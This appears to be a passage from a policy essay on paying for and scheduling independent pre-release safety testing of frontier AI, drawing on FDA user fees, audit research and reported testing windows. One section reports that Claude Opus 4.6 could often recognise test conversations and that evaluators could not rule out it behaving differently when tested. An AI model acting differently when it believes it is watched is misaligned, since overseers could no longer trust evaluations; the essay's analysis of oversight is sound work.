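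- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- They should be open about their methods, access and findings. The company may redact only for specific reasons, such as security or privacy, and within a time limit.
- The company should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators should be confident that their funding would continue.
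- They should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

These conditions would make it considerably safer for a developer to pay for its own testing, but the company would still choose the evaluator. The funding condition is also hard to meet if the company pays, because it can decline to renew a contract without giving a reason. A multi-year contract paid in advance would help for a while. If several evaluators work in the same company, someone should be more likely to notice if one of them plays down a problem.

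Evaluators who work inside a company for months may also come to share its point of view. Some researchers have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Duflo and colleagues found, encouragingly, that the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while embedded evaluators see their hosts every day. Rotating evaluators would limit this problem, but newcomers would need training.

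| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays the tester | Remaining pressure after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | Developer | Developer | The tester may lose the contract and future access |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | The fund, mainly from developers' contributions | A developer may stop contributing |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Industry fees help to fund testers | A developer may leave the scheme |
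| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Developer | Left open, but pay can't depend on findings | The developer may not renew the arrangement |

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes another model, in which the government sets safety standards and licensed private organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them. Developers can opt in to gain more legal certainty and a trusted signal that their systems meet the standards. Competition could bring in new testers and encourage better methods, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose their own verifiers. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. That risk is greatest when developers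 pick their own tester and its certificate reduces their liability.

### Why Brundage and colleagues recommend no payment model yet

Brundage and colleagues are wary of letting companies pay their own auditors. They fear that auditors competing for contracts would approve companies without real scrutiny, as they think happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Of the alternatives, they think having insurers or regulators pay deserves particular attention. But they don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work and it is unclear which would suit frontier AI. They call for urgent research and want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies to hire their own auditors.

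Their caution about where the money should come from is justified. The case for taking the choice of tester away from the developer is stronger, even though the experiment in Gujarat could not isolate the effect of doing so. Under any of these payment models, a developer that could still dismiss its tester could punish it for an honest report.

A rule that let developers keep paying for now could still include some of their other safeguards. They would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the company, make everyone else involved disclose any they hold, and keep auditing separate from consulting. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms to make it harder to shop around for a favourable auditor.

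### Objections to central assignment

One objection to random assignment is that there are too few qualified testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all offering much the same service. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. These organisations also specialise, so a random draw might send experts on deception to test for biological risks.

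The administrator can avoid this by drawing only from testers qualified for the particular risk, and by giving more work to those with more capacity, as the researchers in Gujarat did. A lead tester could hire specialists for the parts it can't do itself. If only one organisation is qualified, central assignment still protects it because the developer can't reject it for being too critical. The administrator should set the fee in advance, since a tester without competitors could otherwise charge whatever it liked. Better terms may also attract more testers. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it could use.

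A new tester needs time to learn a developer's systems, and changing testers for every release would waste much of that time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where getting to know a client is expensive. A tester could stay with the same developer for several releases before rotating, as long as the developer could not end the assignment early.

Developers also have good reason to worry about security, because central assignment could force them to give an unreleased model, perhaps without safeguards, to an organisation they don't trust. The administrator could reduce the risk by checking each tester's security before adding it to the list, and by having the most sensitive work done at the developer's offices. It could also let the developer object to a tester over a specific security problem or conflict of interest, and have someone else decide whether the objection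 is valid.

Letting the developer veto a tester without giving reasons would be riskier, though still better than a free choice. Suppose six testers are equally likely to get the next $2 million assignment, and the developer can veto one of them. A tester that expects a veto after a bad report would lose a one-in-six chance of the work, worth about $333,000. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty for hiding a problem would have to be about $3.3 million to outweigh that loss, compared with $10 million in the earlier example.

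The most serious objection to central assignment is that the industry or politicians may capture the administrator, which would hold power taken from many developers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it wants Congress to ensure that those agencies can still oversee private auditors effectively. Its clearinghouse would face the same political pressure.

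A random draw provides some protection because it leaves the administrator little discretion over assignments. Before the draw, the administrator could publish the list of qualified testers and the method of drawing so that outsiders could check the result. A separate body could handle accreditation, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, and another could commission the back-checks. But whoever controls the list can still remove a critical tester. The rule should therefore state the grounds for removal and let the tester appeal to a court or another body outside the administrator's control.

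## Setting a fee or levy

A regulator or fund that assigns testers needs income that no developer can cut off. Drug companies have paid user fees to the FDA for more than thirty years, so there is a long record of how such charges work and what can go wrong with them.

### How the drug fees work

Congress authorised the fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Before that, the FDA was short of money and its reviews were slow and unpredictable, according to *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026), a briefing from the biotechnology industry's trade group, BIO.

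A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug. After approval it pays a programme fee every year for each product, up to five products per application. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the rates for the 2027 financial year, which began on 1 October 2026:

| Fee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Application that requires clinical data | $4,600,753 |
| Application that does not | $2,300,376 |
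| Programme fee, per product per year | $416,857 |

The FDA's application fee for a drug is due on submission. If the FDA rejects the drug after review, the company doesn't get the money back, but it can resubmit the application without paying again. If the FDA refuses to accept the application for review, it refunds 75 per cent of the fee.

The FDA sets its rates by working backwards from a revenue target, which is determined by a formula in the law and adjusted for inflation and workload. Programme fees have to supply 80 per cent of the target and application fees 20 per cent, and the FDA divides each part by the number of payers it expects. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives a target of $1.479 billion for 2025, so application fees had to raise about $296 million. At $4.3 million each, that meant about 69 full fees, and the FDA received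 68. Exemptions make the fee higher for everyone else, and about 43 per cent of applications that year were charged nothing, mostly because they were for rare diseases.

The fees go into a shared fund, so a company's fee is not the price of reviewing its own drug. Fees covered 7 per cent of the cost of drug review in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By 2025 they covered 77 per cent, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion.

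RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists the fee for a full medical device application at $636,732, about a seventh of the drug fee. A maker that only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale pays $28,653. Device fees covered 44 per cent of the programme's costs in 2023, and taxpayers covered the rest.

### A floor under public funding

Congress wanted the fees to add to public money, not replace it. The FDA may therefore collect and spend them only if the public money it spends on drug review stays above a floor, set at its 1997 level of roughly $148 million and adjusted for inflation. In 2025 the floor was $287.6 million, and the FDA spent $399 million of public money.

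Public spending on drug review has grown faster than inflation since 1997, but its share of the total cost has shrunk because that cost has grown even faster. If the FDA had spent only the minimum in 2025, taxpayers would have covered about 16 per cent of the cost. A lawmaker who wants the public to keep paying a quarter of the cost of AI testing should write that fraction into the law, since a fixed sum will cover a smaller share as testing expands.

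A floor can also take money from an agency's other work. Agency sources told the trade publication Pink Sheet that a House of Representatives budget bill for 2026 might force the FDA to cut programmes without user fees to keep its fee-backed programmes above their floors (*US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*). An AI institute that does both research and testing could likewise have to cut research to keep its spending on fee-backed testing above a floor.

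### Does the FDA answer to the companies that pay it?

User fees supply nearly 51 per cent of the FDA's 2026 budget, according to Nelson Mullins' *FDA's budget proposals seek to increase user fees, advance MAHA agenda*. Critics worry that this dependence could make the agency's scientists less impartial. BIO replies that the fees "do not influence or guarantee approval" of any drug.

For a single drug, BIO's argument is stronger. The company pays before the FDA decides, and the FDA keeps the money if it rejects the drug. Only approved products incur programme fees, so an approval does bring in new income. But one approval adds at most five programme fees, or about $2.1 million a year, to a scheme that collects nearly $1.5 billion. The FDA also resets its rates every year to meet its revenue target, so extra products mostly lower the fee for everyone.

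The process for renewing the fees is harder to defend. The FDA's authority to collect them expires every five years, next on 30 September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate what the fees will pay for and what the FDA will promise in return, including deadlines for its reviews. Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, a log of the current talks, lists 57 meetings with the industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and 3 with patient groups and other outsiders. Many of the 57 were working sessions on technical subjects, so the count exaggerates the gap a little, but the two sides worked out the details in those sessions.

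In one of the bargains, a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials overseas became a $2 million discount for those that ran them at home, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the version published in August 2026 would halve the application fee if at least one early trial took place in the United States. Congress still has to legislate for this. Where a company runs its first trial has little to do with the cost of reviewing its drug, so the episode is also a warning that a fee schedule can end up serving goals unrelated to testing.

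The proposed agreement would also lower the programme's base funding and slow its yearly growth, according to BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026). The FDA's own commissioner, Marty Makary, had asked for lower fees when the process opened in July 2025 (RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*), so these changes aren't clear evidence of industry pressure. Patient and consumer groups got their overview of the deal in April 2026, when the negotiations were nearly over. The FDA's minutes (2026) record complaints that the agreement contained no measures of public health outcomes and that its emphasis on speed might overshadow safety.

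I would not infer from any of this that FDA scientists approve worse drugs because companies pay them.

But the companies have more say over the agency's priorities than anyone else outside government. An AI law could avoid this by making the power to collect fees permanent, as Congress has done for many of the FDA's other fee programmes. A public review could still revise the rate every few years without giving developers a chance to let the regulator's income lapse.

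### Billing by the hour

A company that applies to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a reactor licence pays for the hours the staff spend on its application. Annual fees from licence holders cover most of the agency's remaining costs.

Hourly billing would charge each developer for the time spent testing its model. At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, 1,000 hours on a minor update would cost $300,000, and 10,000 hours on a new frontier model would cost $3 million. Under a flat fee, both would cost the same. Hourly billing would also give developers a reason to keep good records and supply working model variants on the first day, because delays would increase the bill.

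When an agency charges by the hour, nobody knows the bill in advance, and the agency has less reason to hurry. Worse, a tester that finds something suspicious needs more time to investigate, so the developer pays extra for the hours it least wants the tester to work. A published estimate for each campaign would help with the first problem. For the last one, the regulator should make the final decision on how many hours the work needs, and developers should be able to dispute only the arithmetic, and only after the test is over.

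Billing by the hour also leaves out the cost of computing. In the hypothetical $3 million budget, specialists cost $800,000 and model usage costs $1 million. A rule that copied the nuclear approach would have to bill for both.

### An industry body that its members pay for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerages under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It writes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and licenses professionals, and its members fund this work through fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

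Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea (Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued for something stronger, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

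A private body doesn't have to wait for Congress to appropriate its income, and it can usually pay specialists more than a government can, which helps it compete with AI companies to hire them.

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy criticised the design in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), they argue that industry funding creates much the same conflict of interest as companies paying for their own evaluations, and will probably produce voluntary standards that suit the companies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would keep industry money but have government set the direction. They would also tie funding commitments to model access, so that a company could not pay its share and then refuse to have its models tested.

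A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA, so it can't avoid the fees by leaving, and FINRA can punish its members. Hassabis's body would begin without compulsory membership, so companies could leave to avoid paying, as they can with any voluntary fund. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own, and that someone has to make companies fix what the testers find. Lawmakers who like the FINRA model should start with compulsory membership, which the fees depend on, and government supervision, which the body's credibility depends on.

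### What to charge a levy on

Suppose, as another invented example, that a fund needs $60 million a year, enough for 20 campaigns at $3 million each. The industry earns $100 billion. The rate on revenue is the budget divided by the base:

$60 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.06 per cent

The large developer would pay $6 million on revenue of $10 billion, and the small one would pay $30,000 on revenue of $50 million. Other bases would divide the same $60 million differently. The table assumes that the industry makes 20 releases a year and spends $120 billion on AI data centres and equipment. The large developer accounts for $12 billion of that spending and 10 per cent of all training compute, the computing power used to make models. The small one rents its computers and uses 0.5 per cent of the training compute. Each releases one model a year.

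| Base | Large developer pays | Small developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, at 0.06% | $6 million | $30,000 |
| Capital spending, at 0.05% | $6 million | Nothing |
| Share of training compute | $6 million | $300,000 |
| Number of models released | $3 million | $3 million |

Revenue is the easiest of these to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities. But a company like Google would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest, and the split would be open to dispute when AI is part of a search engine or an office suite. A developer that gives its models away, or hasn't started selling them, would pay almost nothing, however dangerous they were.

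Koivula and Tlaie base contributions to their pooled fund on capital spending. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of what it invests in general-purpose AI, which they estimate would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Five such companies would supply between $50 million and $250 million a year, so the invented $60 million is near the bottom of their range. Their estimate may be too high, because they apply the rate to top companies' capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and some of that presumably goes on things other than AI. A levy on capital spending would rise automatically as the industry builds more. Its main weakness is that many developers rent computing power, so the cloud company that owns the data centre would pay the levy, and a developer could lower its contribution by renting more.

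Training compute is closer to what makes a model powerful, but outsiders can't easily measure it. Developers would also argue about whether to count failed runs or the computing used to produce training data. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a broader objection when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, or more so. Newsom was objecting to using compute and cost to decide which models to regulate. His objection is weaker against a levy, which only has to raise money, as long as the fund can also pay for testing small models.

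A charge per model matches the fund's workload best and discourages developers from submitting models carelessly. But it takes 6 per cent of the small developer's revenue, and companies could avoid it by calling a new model an update, so the fund would need its own definition of a release.

A mixture seems better than any single base. A revenue levy could raise 80 per cent of the $60 million and release fees the other 20 per cent, which is the split the FDA uses. The levy would be 0.048 per cent of revenue, and each of the 20 releases would cost $600,000. The large developer would pay $5.4 million in total. The small one would pay $624,000, which is more than 1 per cent of its revenue, so small companies would probably need a waiver from the release fee. For developers with little revenue, the levy could fall on research spending instead. A proposed California initiative, discussed below,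 would do this in some cases.

### Setting the rate and collecting the money

A law can fix either the levy's rate or the amount it raises. A fixed rate is simple, but AI revenue can change quickly. If the industry's revenue doubled to $200 billion, a rate of 0.06 per cent would double the levy to $120 million, even if the amount of testing needed had not doubled. It is safer to fix the budget, as the FDA's formula does, and recalculate the rate each year. A legal ceiling on the rate would protect developers from a regulator that kept asking for more money. Charging the levy on the previous year's audited revenue would make the fund's income predictable before the year began, apart from any unpaid levies.

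The tax authority is probably the best collector for a revenue levy, since it already checks companies' revenue figures and can pursue those that don't pay. It could pass the money to the fund without telling the testers who paid what. A regulator could collect the release fees, because it knows which models are due for release. A private body could collect either charge, but only if the law let it enforce its bills.

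Whoever collects the money must also be free to spend it. At the end of 2025 the FDA held almost $79 million in drug fees that it couldn't use, because in some earlier years it had collected more than Congress had appropriated. After those years, Congress changed the wording of the law so that the FDA could spend any excess. An AI levy should have that wording from the start.

### What happens in a lean year

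In 2024 the FDA expected about 70 full application fees and received about 53, which left application income 25 per cent below the estimate. Annual programme fees, which are steadier, came in 6 per cent above their estimate and made up almost all of the shortfall, so total income was only 0.12 per cent short. In 2025, however, programme fees fell 5 per cent short and total income was 4 per cent below target.

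The FDA also keeps a reserve. It raises the next year's fees if it expects to hold less than 10 weeks of operating money, and lowers them if it expects to hold more than 14 weeks. It ended 2025 with about 11.5 weeks in reserve. For the $60 million fund, the same 10-to-14-week range would be $11.5 million to $16.2 million.

When developers release fewer models, income from release fees falls, but so does the amount of testing, and the fund only has to find money for its permanent staff. Income from a revenue levy, however, could fall while the number of releases to test stayed the same. If the industry's revenue dropped by a quarter and the rate stayed at 0.06 per cent, the fund would be $15 million short, the cost of five campaigns. A full 14-week reserve would just cover that shortfall for one year.

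The rule must also cover what happens if the reserve runs out. If developers could release models untested whenever the fund was empty, they would benefit from keeping it underfunded. But if they had to wait, a budget mistake could delay a safe product for months. A sensible compromise is to let the fund bill every contributor again, up to a set limit. If that isn't enough, the developer next in line could advance the fund the cost of its own test and deduct it from later levies, with the fund still choosing and paying the tester.

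### California's estimates of administrative costs

The $60 million covers only the tests. Someone also has to accredit the testers, handle complaints and collect unpaid bills, and California has produced two estimates of what such work might cost.

The cheaper scheme was AB 1405, a bill to create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The state agency that would have run it expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Auditors would pay enrolment fees, capped at the agency's reasonable administrative costs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that no state law yet required such audits, so it was hard to guess how many auditors would enrol. If 50 did, each would have to pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year to cover the agency's costs. A commercial auditor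 could pass that on to its clients, but a nonprofit like METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, could not.

Adding the cost to the levy would be simpler. An extra $5 million to $10 million would raise the invented rate from 0.06 per cent to between 0.065 and 0.07 per cent. The large developer would pay up to $1 million more and the small one up to $5,000 more.

A full regulator would cost more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed initiative to create a state AI safety commission, which would certify companies' safety plans, conduct investigations and approve independent evaluators. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would cover this through registration fees, penalties and an annual charge of up to 0.5 per cent of their California revenue or, in some cases, a charge based on their AI research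 spending in the state. If the commission cost $30 million a year, adding it to the invented fund would raise the rate to 0.09 per cent, and a third of the money would go on administration and enforcement.

The office also warned that companies might change their research or investment in California in response to the measure. A levy on local research is easier to avoid than one on local sales, because a company can move its researchers to another state more easily than it can move its customers.

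A regulator funded by a new levy always needs staff before the first payments arrive. The initiative would therefore let the state lend the commission up to $10 million if registration fees did not raise enough. The commission would have to repay the money with interest within three years of the first annual charges.

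## Setting how long testing may take

A payment rule that settles who pays the tester still leaves open how long the tester may hold up a release. For a large developer, the time can cost far more than the test. In the invented example, a campaign costs $3 million and lasts 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. Suppose the large developer would earn $5 million more profit each day with the new model on sale. If testing postpones the release by the full 28 days, the cost of delay is:

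28 × $5 million = $140 million

That is about 47 times the tester's bill. Shortening testing by one working week would save the developer $35 million, enough to pay for eleven more test campaigns.

### When delay costs less

The $140 million figure applies only if the model is otherwise ready to go on sale. The developer may need three of the four weeks anyway to prepare servers, write documentation and finish its own tests. Outside testing then delays the release by one week, and that delay costs $35 million. If the other launch work takes as long as the outside test, the test causes no delay, so this cost is zero.

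The developer's loss also depends on whether its competitors have to wait. Some of the $5 million a day comes from customers who would otherwise choose a rival's model. If that share is $3 million, and a rule delays every developer's releases equally, the developer loses only the other $2 million a day, or $56 million over the window.

The small developer in the example has one two-hundredth of the large one's revenue. If its profits are in proportion, a 28-day delay would cost it $700,000, less than a quarter of the $3 million bill. It would probably accept a longer window in exchange for a lower fee, while the large developer would rather pay more for a shorter one.

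None of these figures measures the cost to society. Profit that moves to a rival stays in the economy, but customers are worse off when a useful product arrives late. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that government review could delay access to new capabilities for companies that rely on frontier models.

Large developers should be willing to pay for faster testing. If doubling the tester's budget to $6 million cut the window to 10 business days, the developer would spend $3 million more and save $70 million. At least for the largest releases, a rule that keeps fees low by making testers work slowly costs developers more than it saves them. Extra money can buy computing power and more specialists, but some work is hard to speed up. A study with human participants takes as long as the participants need, and new specialists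 have to learn the system before they can help much.

### How long testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most convenient list of test windows. Readers should use it with some caution, because the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person then spot-checked it and made corrections. In the table below, the entry for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's system card, and the last two come from reports by METR and SecureBio. The others rely on quotations in miclchen's list, and anyone drafting a law should check those quotations against the original documents.

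| Model and release date | Tester | Reported window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release | Not stated |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | Early March to the release on 13 May | About 50 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took a single week | About 5 |
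| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | About 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | About 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 10 July to 1 August, for preliminary results | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week, from 22 September | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November, for preliminary results | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days, from 13 November | About 6 |
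| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November | 15 |

Since GPT-4o, none of these windows has reached 20 business days. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table doesn't show a steady decline, though. SecureBio had six weekdays for GPT-5.5 and fifteen for GPT-6.2 Astra seven months later. The table also leaves out tests of undisclosed length, so it may not be typical of the industry.

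The figures are not strictly comparable either. The GPT-4o window covers many people with access to successive versions of the model, and nobody has said how long each person worked. The US testing centre CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red teaming. For o3, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days, so a rule should specify working days or calendar days.

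### Claude Opus 4.6

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, AISI spent its three working days on a narrow question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it in-house. AISI found no sabotage, but it did find that the model could pick out which of two conversations was a test 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5. That is a useful amount of information for three days' work. But AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, had not looked at other ways the model could cause harm, and could not rule out that the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests.

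Apollo Research received an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development, on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. In a summary published by Anthropic, the two companies wrote that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. The model went on sale on 5 February.

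Anthropic and Apollo deserve credit for reporting that the test was inconclusive. A few more days probably would not have changed the result, because Apollo had to invent new experiments first. Funders should pay for that work before the testing window opens.

### Twenty business days in Europe, up to thirty days in America

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, says that evaluation teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most kinds of serious risk and most test methods. Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate time on the same basis. A standard called AEF-1, which miclchen quotes, uses the same figure for substantially new systems.

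The Code doesn't explain why its drafters chose 20 days. The figure looks reasonable compared with the times in the table, because it is a little longer than METR and SecureBio had for some of their fuller work. But nobody seems to have tested how many more problems testers find in 20 days than in 10.

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most capable models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the government would get access to them up to 30 days before a wider release. Under an earlier plan, the period could have been 90 days, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

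Twenty business days come to 28 calendar days, so a test of the length in the EU Code would just fit into the American period. But the EU figure is a minimum and the American one is a maximum, so a developer that gave the US government two days would still be within "up to 30 days". The law firm Pillsbury notes that the American period ends when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it.

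The scheme is voluntary, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. That would be easier if everyone knew the review rules, but in September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the rules were secret and only big companies had read them.

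### What deadlines did to drug review

Drug regulation provides much better evidence on time limits. When Congress let the FDA charge user fees in 1992, the agency promised in return to meet review deadlines. The usual goals are now ten months for a standard drug and six months for one that could be a major advance. The FDA has to decide by then, but it can reject the drug. GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

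Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated the value of the faster reviews. They worked out how much sooner drugs had reached the market and put a value on the additional sales. Drug companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion. The total gain was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the new law and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, these drugs had caused the loss of no more than about 56,000 years of life, so the smallest estimate of the benefit was 2.5 times the largest estimate of the harm.

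This is a strong case for faster review, though not necessarily for deadlines, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. An earlier study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2003) found staffing was the main influence on review times. The estimate of harm left out drugs that stayed on the market but turned out to be more dangerous than doctors had thought.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that approvals had bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before their deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Companies withdraw so few drugs that the withdrawal estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval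 of 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff disputed these results in the same journal. They said the data contained errors and that the association was no longer statistically significant once they corrected them. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn revised their data and maintained that their main conclusion held.

Later work mostly supports them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues did a larger analysis in 2012 and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested this may be because deadlines cut short the discussions at the end of a review. In 2017, Downing, Shah and colleagues studied 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Products approved close to their deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other products. Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less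 than half the rate of the others.

The last result suggests that a quick review is not dangerous in itself. Reviewers can finish early with drugs that are easy to judge, so the difficult ones are left when the deadline arrives. This also makes the studies of deadlines harder to interpret, because a drug that took until the last week may have been riskier from the start, and researchers can only partly adjust for that.

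Philipson's and Carpenter's teams can both be right, because they made different comparisons. Philipson and colleagues weighed the total gains and losses with and without the policy. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs reviewed under the same policy, according to when they were approved. Faster review could have saved many lives overall even if the deadlines led to some bad decisions in the final weeks. If so, the best response is to keep reviews fast but reduce the rush in the final weeks, for instance by allowing more time for cases that turn out to be difficult.

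### Too few notified bodies

A time limit also needs enough testers to meet it. The EU learned this with its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 after the PIP breast implant scandal. The regulation made notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, reapply for authorisation under stricter rules. Manufacturers then needed new certificates, even for many devices that had been on sale for years. The old certificates would expire by May 2024.

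By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's proposal to change the deadlines. Nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire between 2022 and May 2024, about 17,000 of them in the last five months of that period. At their current pace, the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by May 2024. The whole EU had 36 notified bodies. Many manufacturers had also added to the backlog by applying late or sending incomplete documents.

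The Commission feared that hospitals would run short of devices, so in March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by that September. The EU had already delayed the start of the regulation by a year because of the pandemic.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose, to invent an example, that there are five qualified test teams and each campaign occupies one team for 20 business days. In a year of 250 business days, the teams can finish 62.5 campaigns. If developers want to release 75 models, the backlog after the first year is 12.5 campaigns. The next developer to apply then waits 50 business days, or 70 calendar days, for its test to begin. At $5 million per calendar day, the wait costs it $350 million, on top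 of the $140 million for the testing window itself. Developers also tend to want tests at the same time, so queues would form in busy months even if the teams had enough capacity for the whole year.

When Europe postponed its deadline, the devices affected already had certificates under the old rules. A new AI model has no earlier certificate, so postponing the requirement would mean releasing it without the test. It would be wiser to introduce the rule in stages, starting with the most capable models, and to extend it only when there are enough testers. The fund could also pay some teams to stay available in quiet months. Keeping a team of 25 specialists idle for 20 business days would cost $800,000 at the rates in the invented budget, which is less than the large developer loses in one day of queueing.

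### Fixed or risk-based windows

The simplest rule gives every model the same testing window, so developers can plan for it and nobody has to argue about which category a model belongs in. But 20 business days is too long for a small update and may be too short for a model with a dangerous new ability. The EU Code already makes a similar distinction by not requiring outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has been through the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on simple tests of general and dangerous abilities.

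Reasonable limits might be 5 business days for such an update and 20 for anything more capable. A tester with a specific, serious finding could ask for up to 10 more. The regulator would decide on the request, so that a tester could not extend its own contract.

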